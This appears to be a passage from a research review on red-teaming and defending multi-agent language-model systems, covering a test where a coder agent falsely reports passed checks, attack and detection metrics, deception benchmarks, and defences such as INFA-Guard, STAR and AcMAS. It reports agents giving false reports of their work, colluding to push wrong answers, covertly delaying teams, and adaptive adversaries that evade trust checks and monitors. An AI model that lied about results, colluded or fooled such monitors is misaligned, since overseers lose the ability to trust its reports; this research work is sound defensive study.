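A test that used only faulty programs would miss how often language models report flaws in correct code. On the vulnerable files alone, false reassurance seems to have made every model a worse reviewer, but the patched files show that the models had been reporting flaws almost everywhere. Reassurance made Sonnet less likely to report any flaw, but it widened the gap between its reporting rates for vulnerable and patched files from 2 percentage points to 21. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise found that language models often reject correct code.

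The reviewer also has to identify the known flaw. Under the neutral description, 46% to 71% of the reports on vulnerable files, depending on the model, pointed to something else. The specification below accounts for both problems.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a false report of passed checks make the reviewer approve faulty code that it would otherwise reject? |
| Harm | The reviewer approves a program that fails its specification |
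| Adversary's goal | To get the submitted program approved |
| Adversary's knowledge | The specification, the true test results and the reviewer's checklist |
| Adversary's powers | One message to the reviewer with each submission |
| Adversary's limits | It cannot alter the test log, the reviewer's instructions or tools, or the program after submission |
| Programs | Matched pairs, identical except that one has a single semantic fault |
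| Environment | An isolated machine, where the reviewer sees the specification, the program and the message |
| Access to evidence | The reviewer can open the true test log in half of the trials and has no log in the other half |
| Misleading agent | A scripted coder that uses several fixed wordings of each message |
| Target | A reviewer with its ordinary instructions, no warning and no memory of other trials |
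| Response | Approve or reject, with the location of any fault |
| Main result | The change in approvals of faulty programs when the coder falsely reports a pass |

A scripted coder suits this question because it cannot refuse or improvise, so every reviewer receives the same lie. But it can't answer the reviewer's questions, so the result applies only to a lie told in a single message. Each pair of programs goes through all the conditions below in random order.

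| Message to the reviewer | With the faulty program | With the sound program |
|---|---|---|
| A note of similar length that does not mention checks | Shows how often the reviewer misses the fault unaided | Shows how often it rejects good code unaided |
| The coder reports that all checks passed | The lie under test | The same words, but true |
| The coder reports that a check failed | An honest report | A false alarm |
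| The coder reports a pass, and a second agent reports the log truthfully | An honest dissenter contradicts the lie | The second agent confirms the coder's report |

Before the main runs, the testers run the checks on every program to confirm that the faulty ones fail and the sound ones pass. They also have the reviewer assess a separate set of programs without any claim about checks. If it already approves nearly every faulty program, a lie can barely raise the approval rate, and the testers need faults that are easier to spot. During the runs, software records whether each message arrived and whether the reviewer opened the log. The number of pairs depends on the smallest effect that the testers want to detect.

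If the reviewer approves 20% of faulty programs after the neutral note and 50% after the false report, the lie has raised the rate of wrong approvals by 30 percentage points. How serious this is depends on the evidence the reviewer had. A reviewer without the log may reasonably give some weight to a report from a usually honest colleague, as the target did in the war game. If the log was available, approving a program whose recorded checks failed is a clear error, and the log-access records show whether the reviewer failed to look or looked and believed the coder anyway.

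To test whether a coder would choose to tell this lie, researchers would reverse the roles. A language model would play the coder, and a script would play the reviewer. The coder would receive a failing log and an ordinary instruction to submit its work. It could report the failure, try to fix the program or claim a pass. Because the coder's report is a factual claim, Zaman and colleagues' results suggest varying the difficulty first, for example by changing how many checks fail and how hard the fault is to repair.

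## How results are measured and what they can show

The reviewer test produces one verdict per trial. When several agents decide together, an adversary may mislead some of them without changing the group's decision, so one trial can produce results that seem to conflict.

Suppose five reviewers vote on whether a program is safe, and the program has a flaw. A coder who has no vote messages all five reviewers. The coder is honest in the clean run and misleading in the attacked run. The table shows the final probability each reviewer gives to the wrong answer, that the program is safe.

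| Reviewer | Clean run | Attacked run | Vote in the attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | Right |
| B | 10% | 30% | Right |
| C | 20% | 45% | Right |
| D | 30% | 70% | Wrong |
| E | 30% | 75% | Wrong |

The coder misleads D and E, but the group still rejects the program by three votes to two. Four common measures give different results for this trial.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
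| Attack success rate per agent | Targets that change from right to wrong ÷ targets that are right in the clean run | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
| Attack success rate per system | Tasks on which the group changes from right to wrong ÷ tasks it gets right in the clean run | 0 ÷ 1 = 0% |
| Loss of task accuracy | Group accuracy in the clean run − group accuracy in the attacked run | 0 points |
| Belief shift | Average probability of the wrong answer in the attacked run − the same average in the clean run | 48% − 20% = 28 points |

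Only the belief shift shows how close C came to changing its vote, which would have changed the verdict. The attack's success rate against the system also differs from the loss of accuracy over many tasks. If a group solves 80 of 100 tasks in the clean run, and an attack spoils ten of those answers but corrects four others, the attack's success rate is 12.5% (ten of 80) and accuracy falls by six points.

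Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, found the opposite pattern to the invented trial. Three of five GPT-4o agents colluded on a wrong answer, and an orchestrator read all five answers and decided the final one. The system's answer changed from right to wrong in 15 of the 53 tasks it had solved in the clean run (28.3%). However, at most 3.3% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The colluders seem to have succeeded mainly by supplying most of the answers, not by persuading their peers. In one example, both honest agents dropped the right answer and called the question inconclusive or ambiguous, which a count of switches to wrong answers would miss.

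A high success rate doesn't guarantee that the attacker gains anything. In the scheduling test by Smith, Guo and colleagues, telling an agent to persuade raised the share of runs in which it won its preferred slot from 2.7% to 36.3%. But 34.9% of the runs ended with no meeting, so the agent's average outcome hardly changed.

Defences need a measure of their own, the false alarm rate:

false alarm rate = honest messages flagged ÷ all honest messages

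Suppose a monitor reads 100 messages, of which five are misleading and 95 are honest. If it flags four of the misleading messages and 19 of the honest ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 20%, but 19 of the 23 messages it flags are honest.

### Ordinary error and honest persuasion

Some of the changes that researchers attribute to an attack would have happened without one, because language models' outputs vary from run to run. If a group of agents normally fails a task 10% of the time, a tester who compares a single clean run with a single attacked run may count a chance failure as a successful attack. Running the clean condition twice shows how often results change without an attack.

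Tests of adversarial persuasion also need a baseline for how often honest peers change an agent's answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, agents running on Ministral abandoned a right answer to a hard arithmetic problem 70% of the time after reading the reasoning of honest copies of themselves. An adversary with a 70% success rate against those agents would be no more harmful than an honest peer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* examined 487 cases in which an agent adopted a peer's answer after reading honest reasoning. About 30% of the changes corrected an error, 34% introduced one, and 36% replaced one wrong answer with another.

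*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compares a misinformed agent with ordinary agents that disagree, a comparison most studies of adversaries lack. One of three agents read a false passage and then debated in good faith. The researchers measured the adoption rate, the probability that an agent which disagrees with a peer holds that peer's answer in the next round. The other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer no more often than that of an ordinary peer who disagreed with them. The misinformed agent did more damage because it disagreed more often, in 50% to 93% of its pairings compared with 7% to 39% for ordinary agents. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary dissenter, which was usually right. If the researchers had reported only the final errors, they could have concluded that the false answer was unusually persuasive.

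A baseline must also give the target the same opportunities to fail as the attack does. In three of Smith, Guo and colleagues' environments, ordinary runs ended at the overseer's first decision, but runs with an influencing agent continued after a rejection. They acknowledge that part of the measured effect comes from the overseer's extra chances to approve. The opposite problem arises when an attack never reaches its target, as happened with some of Zhou and colleagues' planned faults. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) therefore reports success rates both for all trials and for those in which the agent saw the adversarial content.

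### Small samples and repeated attempts

With few runs, chance can produce very different rates. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true success rates that fit the data. For an observed rate p in n runs, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three successes in ten runs give an interval of 11% to 60%. Thirty in 100 give 22% to 40%, and 300 in 1,000 give 27% to 33%. The exact method, which gave the intervals for Chugh and colleagues' false cancellation, is more cautious and produces slightly wider ranges.

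Comparing two rates takes more runs than estimating one. Smith, Guo and colleagues collected over 52,000 usable conversations, with 100 runs for each combination of models, scenario and condition, but for a single pair of models they could reliably detect only differences of roughly 13 to 25 percentage points or more. The interval also depends on the runs being independent samples of what the tester wants to measure. A hundred repeats of one scheduling problem give a good estimate for that problem but little information about others.

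Success rates also depend on the number of attempts, as in Lupinacci and colleagues' count of models that failed at least once. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that a published comparison of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, had given one method more attempts than another. One scored 89% with 392 tries per request, and the other scored 31% with one try. The researchers then sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each without a jailbreak. At least one try worked for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks. Llama 2 is an old model, but repetition helps any agent that can keep messaging its target. A threat model should therefore state how many attempts the adversary gets.

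### Fixed adversaries, missing false alarms and single-agent tests

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (April 2026) criticises agent security tests on three grounds. The first is that most use a fixed adversary, which repeats the same attack whatever the defence does. *SAIGuard* (2026), a later defence for multi-agent systems, was also tested this way, using earlier studies' attack settings, so its results may not hold against an adversary that knows how it works.

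Other researchers have started to use stronger adversaries. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), agents try to gather at one point on a line, and an insider earns a reward for keeping the others apart. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, the attacker tests false answers on a stand-in for the manager agent, and a language model scores how far each one moves the manager's decision. Both adversaries optimise their attacks, but an adaptive adversary must also revise its attack after seeing how the defence responds. The survey recommends reporting results against both fixed and adaptive adversaries.

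Its second criticism is that studies report how many attacks a defence stops but rarely how much legitimate behaviour it blocks. A defence that stopped 95% of attacks with a 40% false alarm rate would be impractical. SAIGuard's main measures are task accuracy and attack success rate. Accuracy reflects some of the harm from false alarms, since a team that loses honest messages should solve fewer tasks, but it doesn't show how many honest messages the defence blocked.

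How well a detector appears to perform can depend heavily on the false alarm rate its users accept. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that looks for signs of false reports in a language model's internal activity. It caught every false report at a false alarm rate of 5% per turn, but only 19% of them at a rate of 1%. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms at different turns are independent, a 5% rate would interrupt 56% of honest runs of that length, and a 1% rate 15%.

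The survey's third criticism is that researchers use single-agent tests to study multi-agent threats. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* similarly finds that most work on defences still relies on filters designed for single agents. Running an old attack on a team doesn't show that interaction between the agents caused the failure, because the attack might have worked just as well on one agent. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore ask researchers to remove the interaction and check whether the failure persists.

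Liu and colleagues make such a comparison by dividing an attack's success rate in a debate by its success rate against a single agent. The ratio was 0.74 when planted documents were meant to corrupt factual answers, so debate made those attacks less successful. When instructions were hidden in office files, unauthorised actions were 1.2 to 3 times as common in debates as with a single agent. In one case, a single agent read a planted bill and ignored it, but five agents persuaded each other to recommend payment, and the orchestrator sent the money.

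The ratio can exceed one even if the agents have no influence on each other, because an unauthorised read counts if any honest agent makes one. If each agent has a 10% chance of doing so, five agents that never communicate have a 41% chance of at least one such read, which gives a ratio of 4.1. A fairer comparison would use five isolated agents. Becker and colleagues made a similar comparison for wrong answers by taking a majority vote among three agents that never communicated, one of which had read the false passage. Debate was never significantly better than this vote.

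### Attacks and teams built around one model

Refining an attack on one model and then trying it on others tends to make the first model look weakest. Chugh and colleagues, for example, refined their false cancellation on GPT-5.4. Choosing test cases by their results causes a similar bias. To study when pressure has most effect, Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had given a deceptive report after receiving a misleading notice at the start. When the notice arrived two turns later, the model deceived in 12 of 23 judged runs. Deception would probably have fallen somewhat even if timing made no difference, because the researchers had picked only tasks on which the model had already deceived.

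Comparisons between models are hard to interpret when the same model plays every role. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-6 Astra, the colluders' success rate fell from 28.3% to 3.3% (2 of 61 tasks). The Wilson intervals are 18% to 42% and 1% to 11%, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the adversaries and their targets changed together, as in McAllister and colleagues' tests, so the targets' better resistance may not be the only cause.

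A team of identical models may also share blind spots, and results from it may not carry over to mixed teams. *SLMJury* (2026) found that weaker agents could corrupt a stronger one's judgement. A team of three different small models scored 84.5%, while its best member scored 87.8% alone. In Smith, Guo and colleagues' scheduling test, an agent instructed to persuade got a worse outcome in five of the six pairings where its target ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model tended to offer a compromise, which the persuader refused. With the two other target models, the instruction improved the persuader's outcome in seven of twelve pairings.

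### Language models as judges

Researchers often use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded or a report was deceptive. Chouldechova and colleagues show how its mistakes affect the result:

expected measured rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If T is 76% and F is 16% for the first system, its measured rate is 46%. If T is 90% and F is 30% for the second, its measured rate is 60%. The second system therefore appears much less safe than the first, although they are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

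Judges can be far less accurate than this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to harmful requests and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. Judges' errors accounted for part of some attacks' success rates. The researchers had selected responses that another automatic judge had already called harmful, so the sample probably contained more difficult cases than usual. *AgentRedBench* (2026) is more reassuring. Claude Haiku played attacker, target and judge in 178 attempts, and GPT-5.4 then judged them again. The two agreed on whether harm had occurred in 92% of cases. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm where Haiku had not, so Haiku's judgments had not inflated its success rate as an attacker.

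A judge may also fail to reach a verdict. In *AgentDecept*, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's judged reports were deceptive, but 72 of its 477 runs had no usable verdict. If all 72 were deceptive, the rate across all runs would be 17%. When the harm is an action, such as sending data to an attacker, testers can avoid these problems by checking whether the agent took that action.

### Targets that recognise a test

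Models can often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias results in either direction, because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being watched, or worse when it thinks its actions have no consequences. In a deception test, a reviewer that recognises the set-up might check the logs more carefully and seem harder to fool than it normally is. A coder might treat lying as part of a game and seem more dishonest than it would be in real use. Smith, Guo and colleagues gave their agents neutral job titles but did not otherwise control for this.

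Evidence is mixed on how much a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made covert behaviour more common, and adding reasoning about being in a test made it less common. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other work in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

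Searching transcripts for remarks about being in a test can't rule out that a model recognised the test, because it can do so without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

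### DecepEval and model rankings

In October 2026, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, measured how much a model's honesty depends on its circumstances. Agents carried out tasks in 28 professional settings and reported on their work. Each of the 1,532 tasks has a neutral version and an induced version with the same facts and tools. The induced version adds pressure (such as a threatened penalty), an incentive, an opportunity to deceive unnoticed, or a conflict between honesty and another demand. The deception rate p is the share of runs that the judge calls deceptive, and the effect of the inducement is

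Δp = p(induced) − p(neutral)

Inducements raised the deception rate for all nine models in all three kinds of task, by an average of 42 percentage points. The table gives the neutral and induced rates for five of the models.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
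| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% → 36% | 22% → 68% | 53% → 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |

On long tasks, Grok 4.5 looks far more honest than Claude Opus 5 under neutral conditions but less honest when offered an inducement. The kind of task can also reverse a ranking. With inducements, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 5 in tool use, but less than a third as often in coding.

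Stronger inducement did not always increase deception. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 four inducements at once instead of one, its deception rate fell from 59% to 19% and its refusals rose from 24% to 57%. They suggest that several inducements together make the manipulation obvious and trigger the model's safeguards. The combination might also have helped the model recognise that it was being tested. They tried this on only one model and added the inducements in a fixed order.

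DecepEval measures whether agents give false reports but does not test whether another agent would believe them. The judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

*AgentDecept*, published the same month, also tests whether agents report honestly under pressure, but ranks some models differently from DecepEval. Claude Opus 5 gave no deceptive reports in 472 judged runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 62 in 414, or 15%. In DecepEval, Sol was the more honest of the two in coding and long tasks, with or without an inducement. Sampling error cannot explain the reversal, because the upper end of the Wilson interval for 0 in 472 is 0.8%. The two benchmarks use different tasks, pressures, definitions of deception and judges. *AgentDecept*'s judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the models under test.

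A ranking based on one score therefore applies only to conditions like those of the test. Zaman and colleagues support this with their finding that rankings in different environments had a near-zero correlation on average. Developers choosing a model need results from work like their own, with the models it will interact with and the pressures it will face. For long tasks with deadlines or rewards, DecepEval's induced rates favour Claude Opus 5 over Grok 4.5, although its neutral rates favour Grok 4.5.

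## Defences that detect or discount a misleading agent

One agent may still mislead the rest even when developers choose their models carefully, so a system needs a way to respond during a discussion. Researchers have tried weighting agents by their past accuracy, looking for suspicious patterns in the messages between them, checking what they write or how they behave, and reading the internal state of the models they run on. Any of these defences can fail by missing an adversary or by silencing an honest agent. Several of the studies below measure only the first kind of failure.

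### Lowering trust in agents with poor records

In the opinion model behind *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, an adversary's influence depends partly on its trust weight, the share of attention that the other agents give it. Abedini and colleagues turn this into a defence by letting the system's owner set the weights. The owner sometimes includes a question with a known answer and scores each agent on the answer it gives before hearing from its peers, so an honest agent loses no trust if its peers later mislead it. Each message then carries its sender's score. The receiving agents are instructed to add up the scores behind each answer and choose the answer with the highest total, even if more agents support another.

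The researchers tried three rules for setting the score:

- In the warm-up rule, agents first answer ten known questions. An agent's trust is the square of the share it gets right, so 80% correct gives 0.64 and 50% gives 0.25. The scores then stay fixed.
- In the random-check rule, every agent starts at 0.5. The owner checks a random fifth of the real questions and adjusts an agent's score gradually, up after a right answer and down after a wrong one.
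- The combined rule starts with the warm-up scores and then adjusts them with random checks.

The table shows the attack success rate, which here is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. The adaptive adversary answers honestly during the warm-up and misleads afterwards.

| Adversary and rule | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
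|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always misleads, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Always misleads, random checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Always misleads, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Adaptive, combined rule | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

The warm-up rule helped every model against an adversary that misled from the start. Random checks helped four of the five. (The paper's text says that the attack became less successful on all of them, but its table shows a rise for MiniMax.)

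Against the adaptive adversary, the warm-up rule was far worse than no defence. An adversary that gets all ten questions right has a trust score of 1, while an honest agent that gets eight right has 0.64. Four such honest agents would still outweigh the adversary by 2.56 to 1 if their scores were added up. The adversary's 95% success rate with GPT-OSS-120B suggests that agents deferred to the most trusted speaker instead of adding up the scores.

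The combined rule undid much of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. Random checks also take time to work. If the owner checks one question in five, an adversary has an 11% chance of getting through its first ten questions unchecked, and it may need to mislead on only one of them. Abedini and colleagues describe their adaptive test as a worst case because the adversary knew when the warm-up was. They also acknowledge that an adversary would be harder to catch if it misled only on particular decisions outside the subjects the known questions cover.

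### Finding the source in the pattern of messages

G-Safeguard, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't need known answers while the team is working. It looks for an adversary in the content of the messages and in the network they travel through:

1. A text-embedding model turns every reply and message into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning.
2. The system arranges these lists as a graph of the agents and their messages.
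3. A graph neural network, which updates each agent's numbers using those of its neighbours, estimates which agents are attackers. Developers train it on discussions in which they have labelled the attackers.
4. The system cuts the channels of any agent it flags.

Cutting off the attacker doesn't help the agents it has already misled. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent infected if the attacker does not control it but it began with the right answer and now gives the wrong one. In the paper's experiments, guarding against attackers alone left the attack success rate 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for tool attacks than guarding against both attackers and infected agents.

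INFA-Guard estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. It uses the agent's latest reply, the change since the previous round and the average over all rounds, because an agent's replies shift when it becomes infected. It also uses the topology. A falsehood can reach an agent only through a channel, so an infected agent should have at least one neighbour that is an attacker or is itself infected. If INFA-Guard flags an agent as infected but flags none of its neighbours, it may drop the flag if the agent is far from any known attacker and its probability of infection isn't rising. Otherwise, it also flags the most suspicious neighbour.

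This inference fails when an agent goes wrong by itself. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* showed that some agents change their answers whenever they reconsider, so INFA-Guard could wrongly identify a neighbour as the cause.

Separating attackers from infected agents matters because they need different remedies. An attacker will produce a new falsehood in the next round, so correcting its last message achieves little. An infected agent is honest but has bad information. Removing it leaves the team with one fewer member, but leaving it alone lets the falsehood spread further. INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, and has a language model rewrite the infected agents' replies. The infected agents stay in the discussion and can recover once they read better messages.

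If a coder has misled a reviewer, INFA-Guard would replace the coder and correct the reviewer. However, the replacement copies another agent's role and memory, so a team might end up with two planners and no coder. The tests wouldn't reveal this problem when all the agents answer the same question.

The table shows the share of agents giving wrong or harmful responses after three rounds. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and communicated through randomly arranged channels. The Inspector, from Huang and colleagues, is an extra agent that reads and corrects every message.

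| Defence | Commonsense | MMLU | Maths | Tool attack | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 41% | 18% | 68% | 38% |
| Inspector | 27% | 19% | 12% | 24% | 26% |
| G-Safeguard | 32% | 18% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| INFA-Guard | 23% | 15% | 7% | 2% | 6% |

On the question-answering tasks, this measure counts any wrong answer, so ordinary mistakes may account for some of what remains. Part of INFA-Guard's advantage over G-Safeguard may come from the model that rewrites the replies. That model was GPT-4o, which is stronger than the agents and was instructed to give the correct answer. G-Safeguard uses no such model. But the Inspector also ran on GPT-4o and did worse than INFA-Guard, so the stronger model probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

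INFA-Guard also did best in most tests with Qwen3-235B. The exception was the tool attack, where INFA-Guard left 3.7% of agents misbehaving, compared with 0.3% for AgentSafe, a defence that restricts which agents can receive sensitive data. Without retraining, INFA-Guard lowered the share of misbehaving agents from 21% to 9% in teams of 20 and from 17% to 9% in teams of 50.

INFA-Guard adds only 7% to the text that language models process and 9% to the text they generate, compared with 227% and 75% for the Inspector. G-Safeguard adds nothing to either, since its detector is not a language model. But INFA-Guard needs labelled training data and cannot act until the agents have completed a round. Zhou and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate, so their results don't show how often INFA-Guard replaced an honest agent.

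### Correcting messages sentence by sentence

A message can be mostly true and still mislead. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces STAR, a defence that checks each sentence separately and is designed to counter cooperating adversaries. In the paper's attack, two adversaries in a team of five read each other's latest messages, and each then either supports its ally's argument or offers a better one. This cooperation lowered the team's average accuracy from 35.7% to 30.3%.

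STAR works in five steps:

1. It splits each message into sentences.
2. A language model judges whether each sentence is true and gives its confidence from 0 to 1. It also writes a correction for every sentence it rejects.
3. STAR adds up the confidence values of the rejected sentences to get the sender's suspicion score.
4. If the score is above 0.3, STAR adds the corrections to the message before the other agents read it.
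5. It leaves the agents it has flagged out of the final vote.

One sentence rejected with a confidence of 0.4 is therefore enough to flag an agent. Long messages are more likely to exceed the limit because the score is a sum, not an average. If the checker wrongly rejected 5% of true sentences, each with a confidence above 0.3, an honest message of ten sentences would have about a 40% chance of being flagged.

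The table shows the team's accuracy against cooperating adversaries. ARGUS is an earlier defence that uses a language model to find and correct misinformation.

| Questions and model | No defence | ARGUS | G-Safeguard | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen-Plus | 72.0% | 79.3% | 84.8% | 85.8% |
| MMLU, GPT-5 nano | 39.3% | 51.5% | 70.3% | 80.0% |
| Commonsense, Qwen-Plus | 53.5% | 74.8% | 68.5% | 82.5% |
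| Commonsense, GPT-5 nano | 8.0% | 24.5% | 45.3% | 59.5% |
| Logic, Qwen-Plus | 43.0% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| Logic, GPT-5 nano | 6.5% | 16.3% | 52.0% | 41.0% |

STAR's advantage is smallest on logic questions, and with GPT-5 nano it does clearly worse than G-Safeguard. A likely reason is that an argument can be invalid even when every sentence in it is true. Most of STAR's benefit comes from the corrections. Without them, GPT-5 nano's accuracy on MMLU fell from 80.0% to 52.8%, whereas letting flagged agents vote lowered it only to 73.8%.

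These tests also show that a defence that works well in one setting can do little in another. In Huang and colleagues' study, the Challenger and Inspector together recovered almost all of one programming team's lost performance, but in these tests they raised GPT-5 nano's accuracy on MMLU only from 39.3% to 41.0%.

STAR roughly doubles the amount of text that the language models process, while ARGUS multiplies it by 7.7. Luo and colleagues report that STAR identified more than 70% of the adversaries in every setting, but they give no false alarm rate. STAR could flag up to three of the five agents in each round, and picking three at random would catch 60% of the adversaries on average. The checker also needs to know the relevant facts. If it does, the team could ask it the question directly, but Luo and colleagues do not compare STAR's results with the checker's own answers.

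### Profiling agents that hide their intentions

Fact-checking cannot catch some misleading agents because they make no false statements. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe four ways an agent can harm a team's work while appearing cooperative. It can keep arguing for a workable but inferior solution, gradually move the discussion to a different problem, present invented conventions as established fact, or delay the team with needless detail. Only the invented conventions require a false statement. A coding agent, for example, can delay the team by repeatedly requesting one more review.

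AgentXposed, a defence by Xie and colleagues, is designed for a user who can read the task and the agents' messages but not their instructions. It puts increasingly probing questions to each agent, based on a personality model called HEXACO and an interrogation method called the Reid technique. It also tracks how each agent influences the discussion over time, and combines the answers and observed behaviour into a profile. If the profile suggests hidden intentions, AgentXposed either sends the agent a message that steers it back to its role or removes it from the team. Xie and colleagues report high detection accuracy against their four attacks and two older ones, and better results with HEXACO than with two other personality models.

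AgentXposed performed much worse in Zhou and colleagues' tests. On maths problems, 18% of agents gave wrong answers with no defence, compared with 27% when AgentXposed steered suspects back to their role and 36% when it removed them. It may have removed honest agents that were helping the others. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the attackers in these tests argued openly for wrong answers, whereas AgentXposed targets agents that hide what they are doing. Its questioning also produced about twice as much text as the agents' own discussion.

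An adversary can answer a questionnaire as an honest agent would. Smith, Guo and colleagues found that models also differ greatly in how readily they confess, so any method that relies on questioning may work much better on some models than on others. Behavioural evidence is also ambiguous, because a conscientious reviewer who insists on another test looks much like an agent trying to cause delay.

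### Reading a model's internal activations

While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which later steps turn into words. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, use them to detect compromised agents whose messages look normal. Their defence, AcMAS, first records the final-layer activations from honest runs, scales each list to length one and averages them. The average, μ, represents normal behaviour. For each new response, AcMAS scales the activations h in the same way and computes their distance from the average:

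δ = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ

The distance is small when the activations point in nearly the same direction as the average. If δ is above 0.12, AcMAS flags the agent, moves its activations towards the average and has it write the response again. The size of the correction is

λ = (δ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12)

with a maximum of 1. At a distance of 0.235, for example, λ is 0.5 and the activations move halfway to the average.

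Xu and colleagues compared AcMAS with two graph-based detectors, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. BlindGuard is trained without labelled attacks. They used five sets of tasks with attacks through prompts, tools and memories, and every agent ran on gpt-oss-20b. The agents either took turns in fixed rounds or worked whenever a task was ready. The table gives the range over the five sets.

| Defence | Attackers detected, fixed rounds | False alarms, fixed rounds | Attackers detected, no rounds | False alarms, no rounds |
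|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 93–95% | 4–6% | 92–94% | 5–7% |
| G-Safeguard | 78–82% | 20–26% | 49–55% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 59–63% | 30–35% | 37–42% | 52–56% |

Without fixed rounds, G-Safeguard flagged attackers hardly more often than honest agents. AcMAS was almost unaffected, because it examines each response separately.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the defence does next. AcMAS has an agent rewrite the response, which takes about 12% of the time the model normally needs to respond. G-Safeguard instead cuts the agent off. On a set of questions that needed five specialists, cutting agents off reduced the share of tasks the team completed from 96% to 68%, while AcMAS kept it at 96%. Checking a response for signs of an attack takes AcMAS only about 0.2% of the model's running time.

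AcMAS also restored accuracy to within two points of its level without an attack on all three benchmarks where Xu and colleagues measured it. This is surprising because, when λ is 1, the correction replaces the agent's final-layer activations with the same average for every question, and that average contains no information about any particular question. The paper doesn't explain how this could restore a specific fact, such as an author's birthplace, so the result needs replication.

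AcMAS may also be detecting unfamiliar work rather than deception. When Xu and colleagues built the average from commonsense questions and applied it to tasks with tools, every honest agent triggered a false alarm. The false-alarm rate fell to 16% after they added 200 honest examples of the new tasks and to 7% after 300. They suggest that rebuilding the average from scratch would take only 50 to 100 examples. Attacks that gradually shift what counts as normal remain an open problem.

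This method requires access to the model's internal state. Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers have this access, as do providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic for their own models, but customers who use a closed model over the internet do not. When two people's assistants negotiate, each person could at most check whether their own assistant has been compromised, and could not inspect the other assistant for signs of lying.

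### When the lone dissenter is right

Suppose five reviewers discuss whether a program is safe. Four have read only the code and say that it is. The fifth, reviewer E, has also read the test log, found a failure, and reports it in every round. E starts out alone, never changes its mind and may gradually win others over, just as a stubborn adversary would. The opinion model would give E and the adversary the same maximum stubbornness, because it has no term for whether an opinion is true.

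No single setting of the warm-up rule handles both cases well. Suppose E got nine of the ten known questions right and the other four reviewers got eight each. Squaring these accuracies gives E a trust of 0.81 and the others 0.64 each, so the wrong answer wins by 2.56 to 0.81. The owner could give more weight to a good record by raising the accuracies to the twelfth power instead, and E would then win narrowly, by 0.28 to 0.27. But an adversary in E's place that had answered all ten questions correctly would also win, by 1 to 0.27, whereas with squaring the honest reviewers would have outvoted it by 2.56 to 1.

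The other defences could also mistake E for an attacker. If E convinces reviewer A, the change in A's replies resembles an infection that began with E. INFA-Guard might then replace E with a copy of a mistaken reviewer and rewrite A's correct reply. STAR's checker might reject E's report of the failure if the checker has not seen the log. AcMAS might flag E because E has been working with material that the others have not read.

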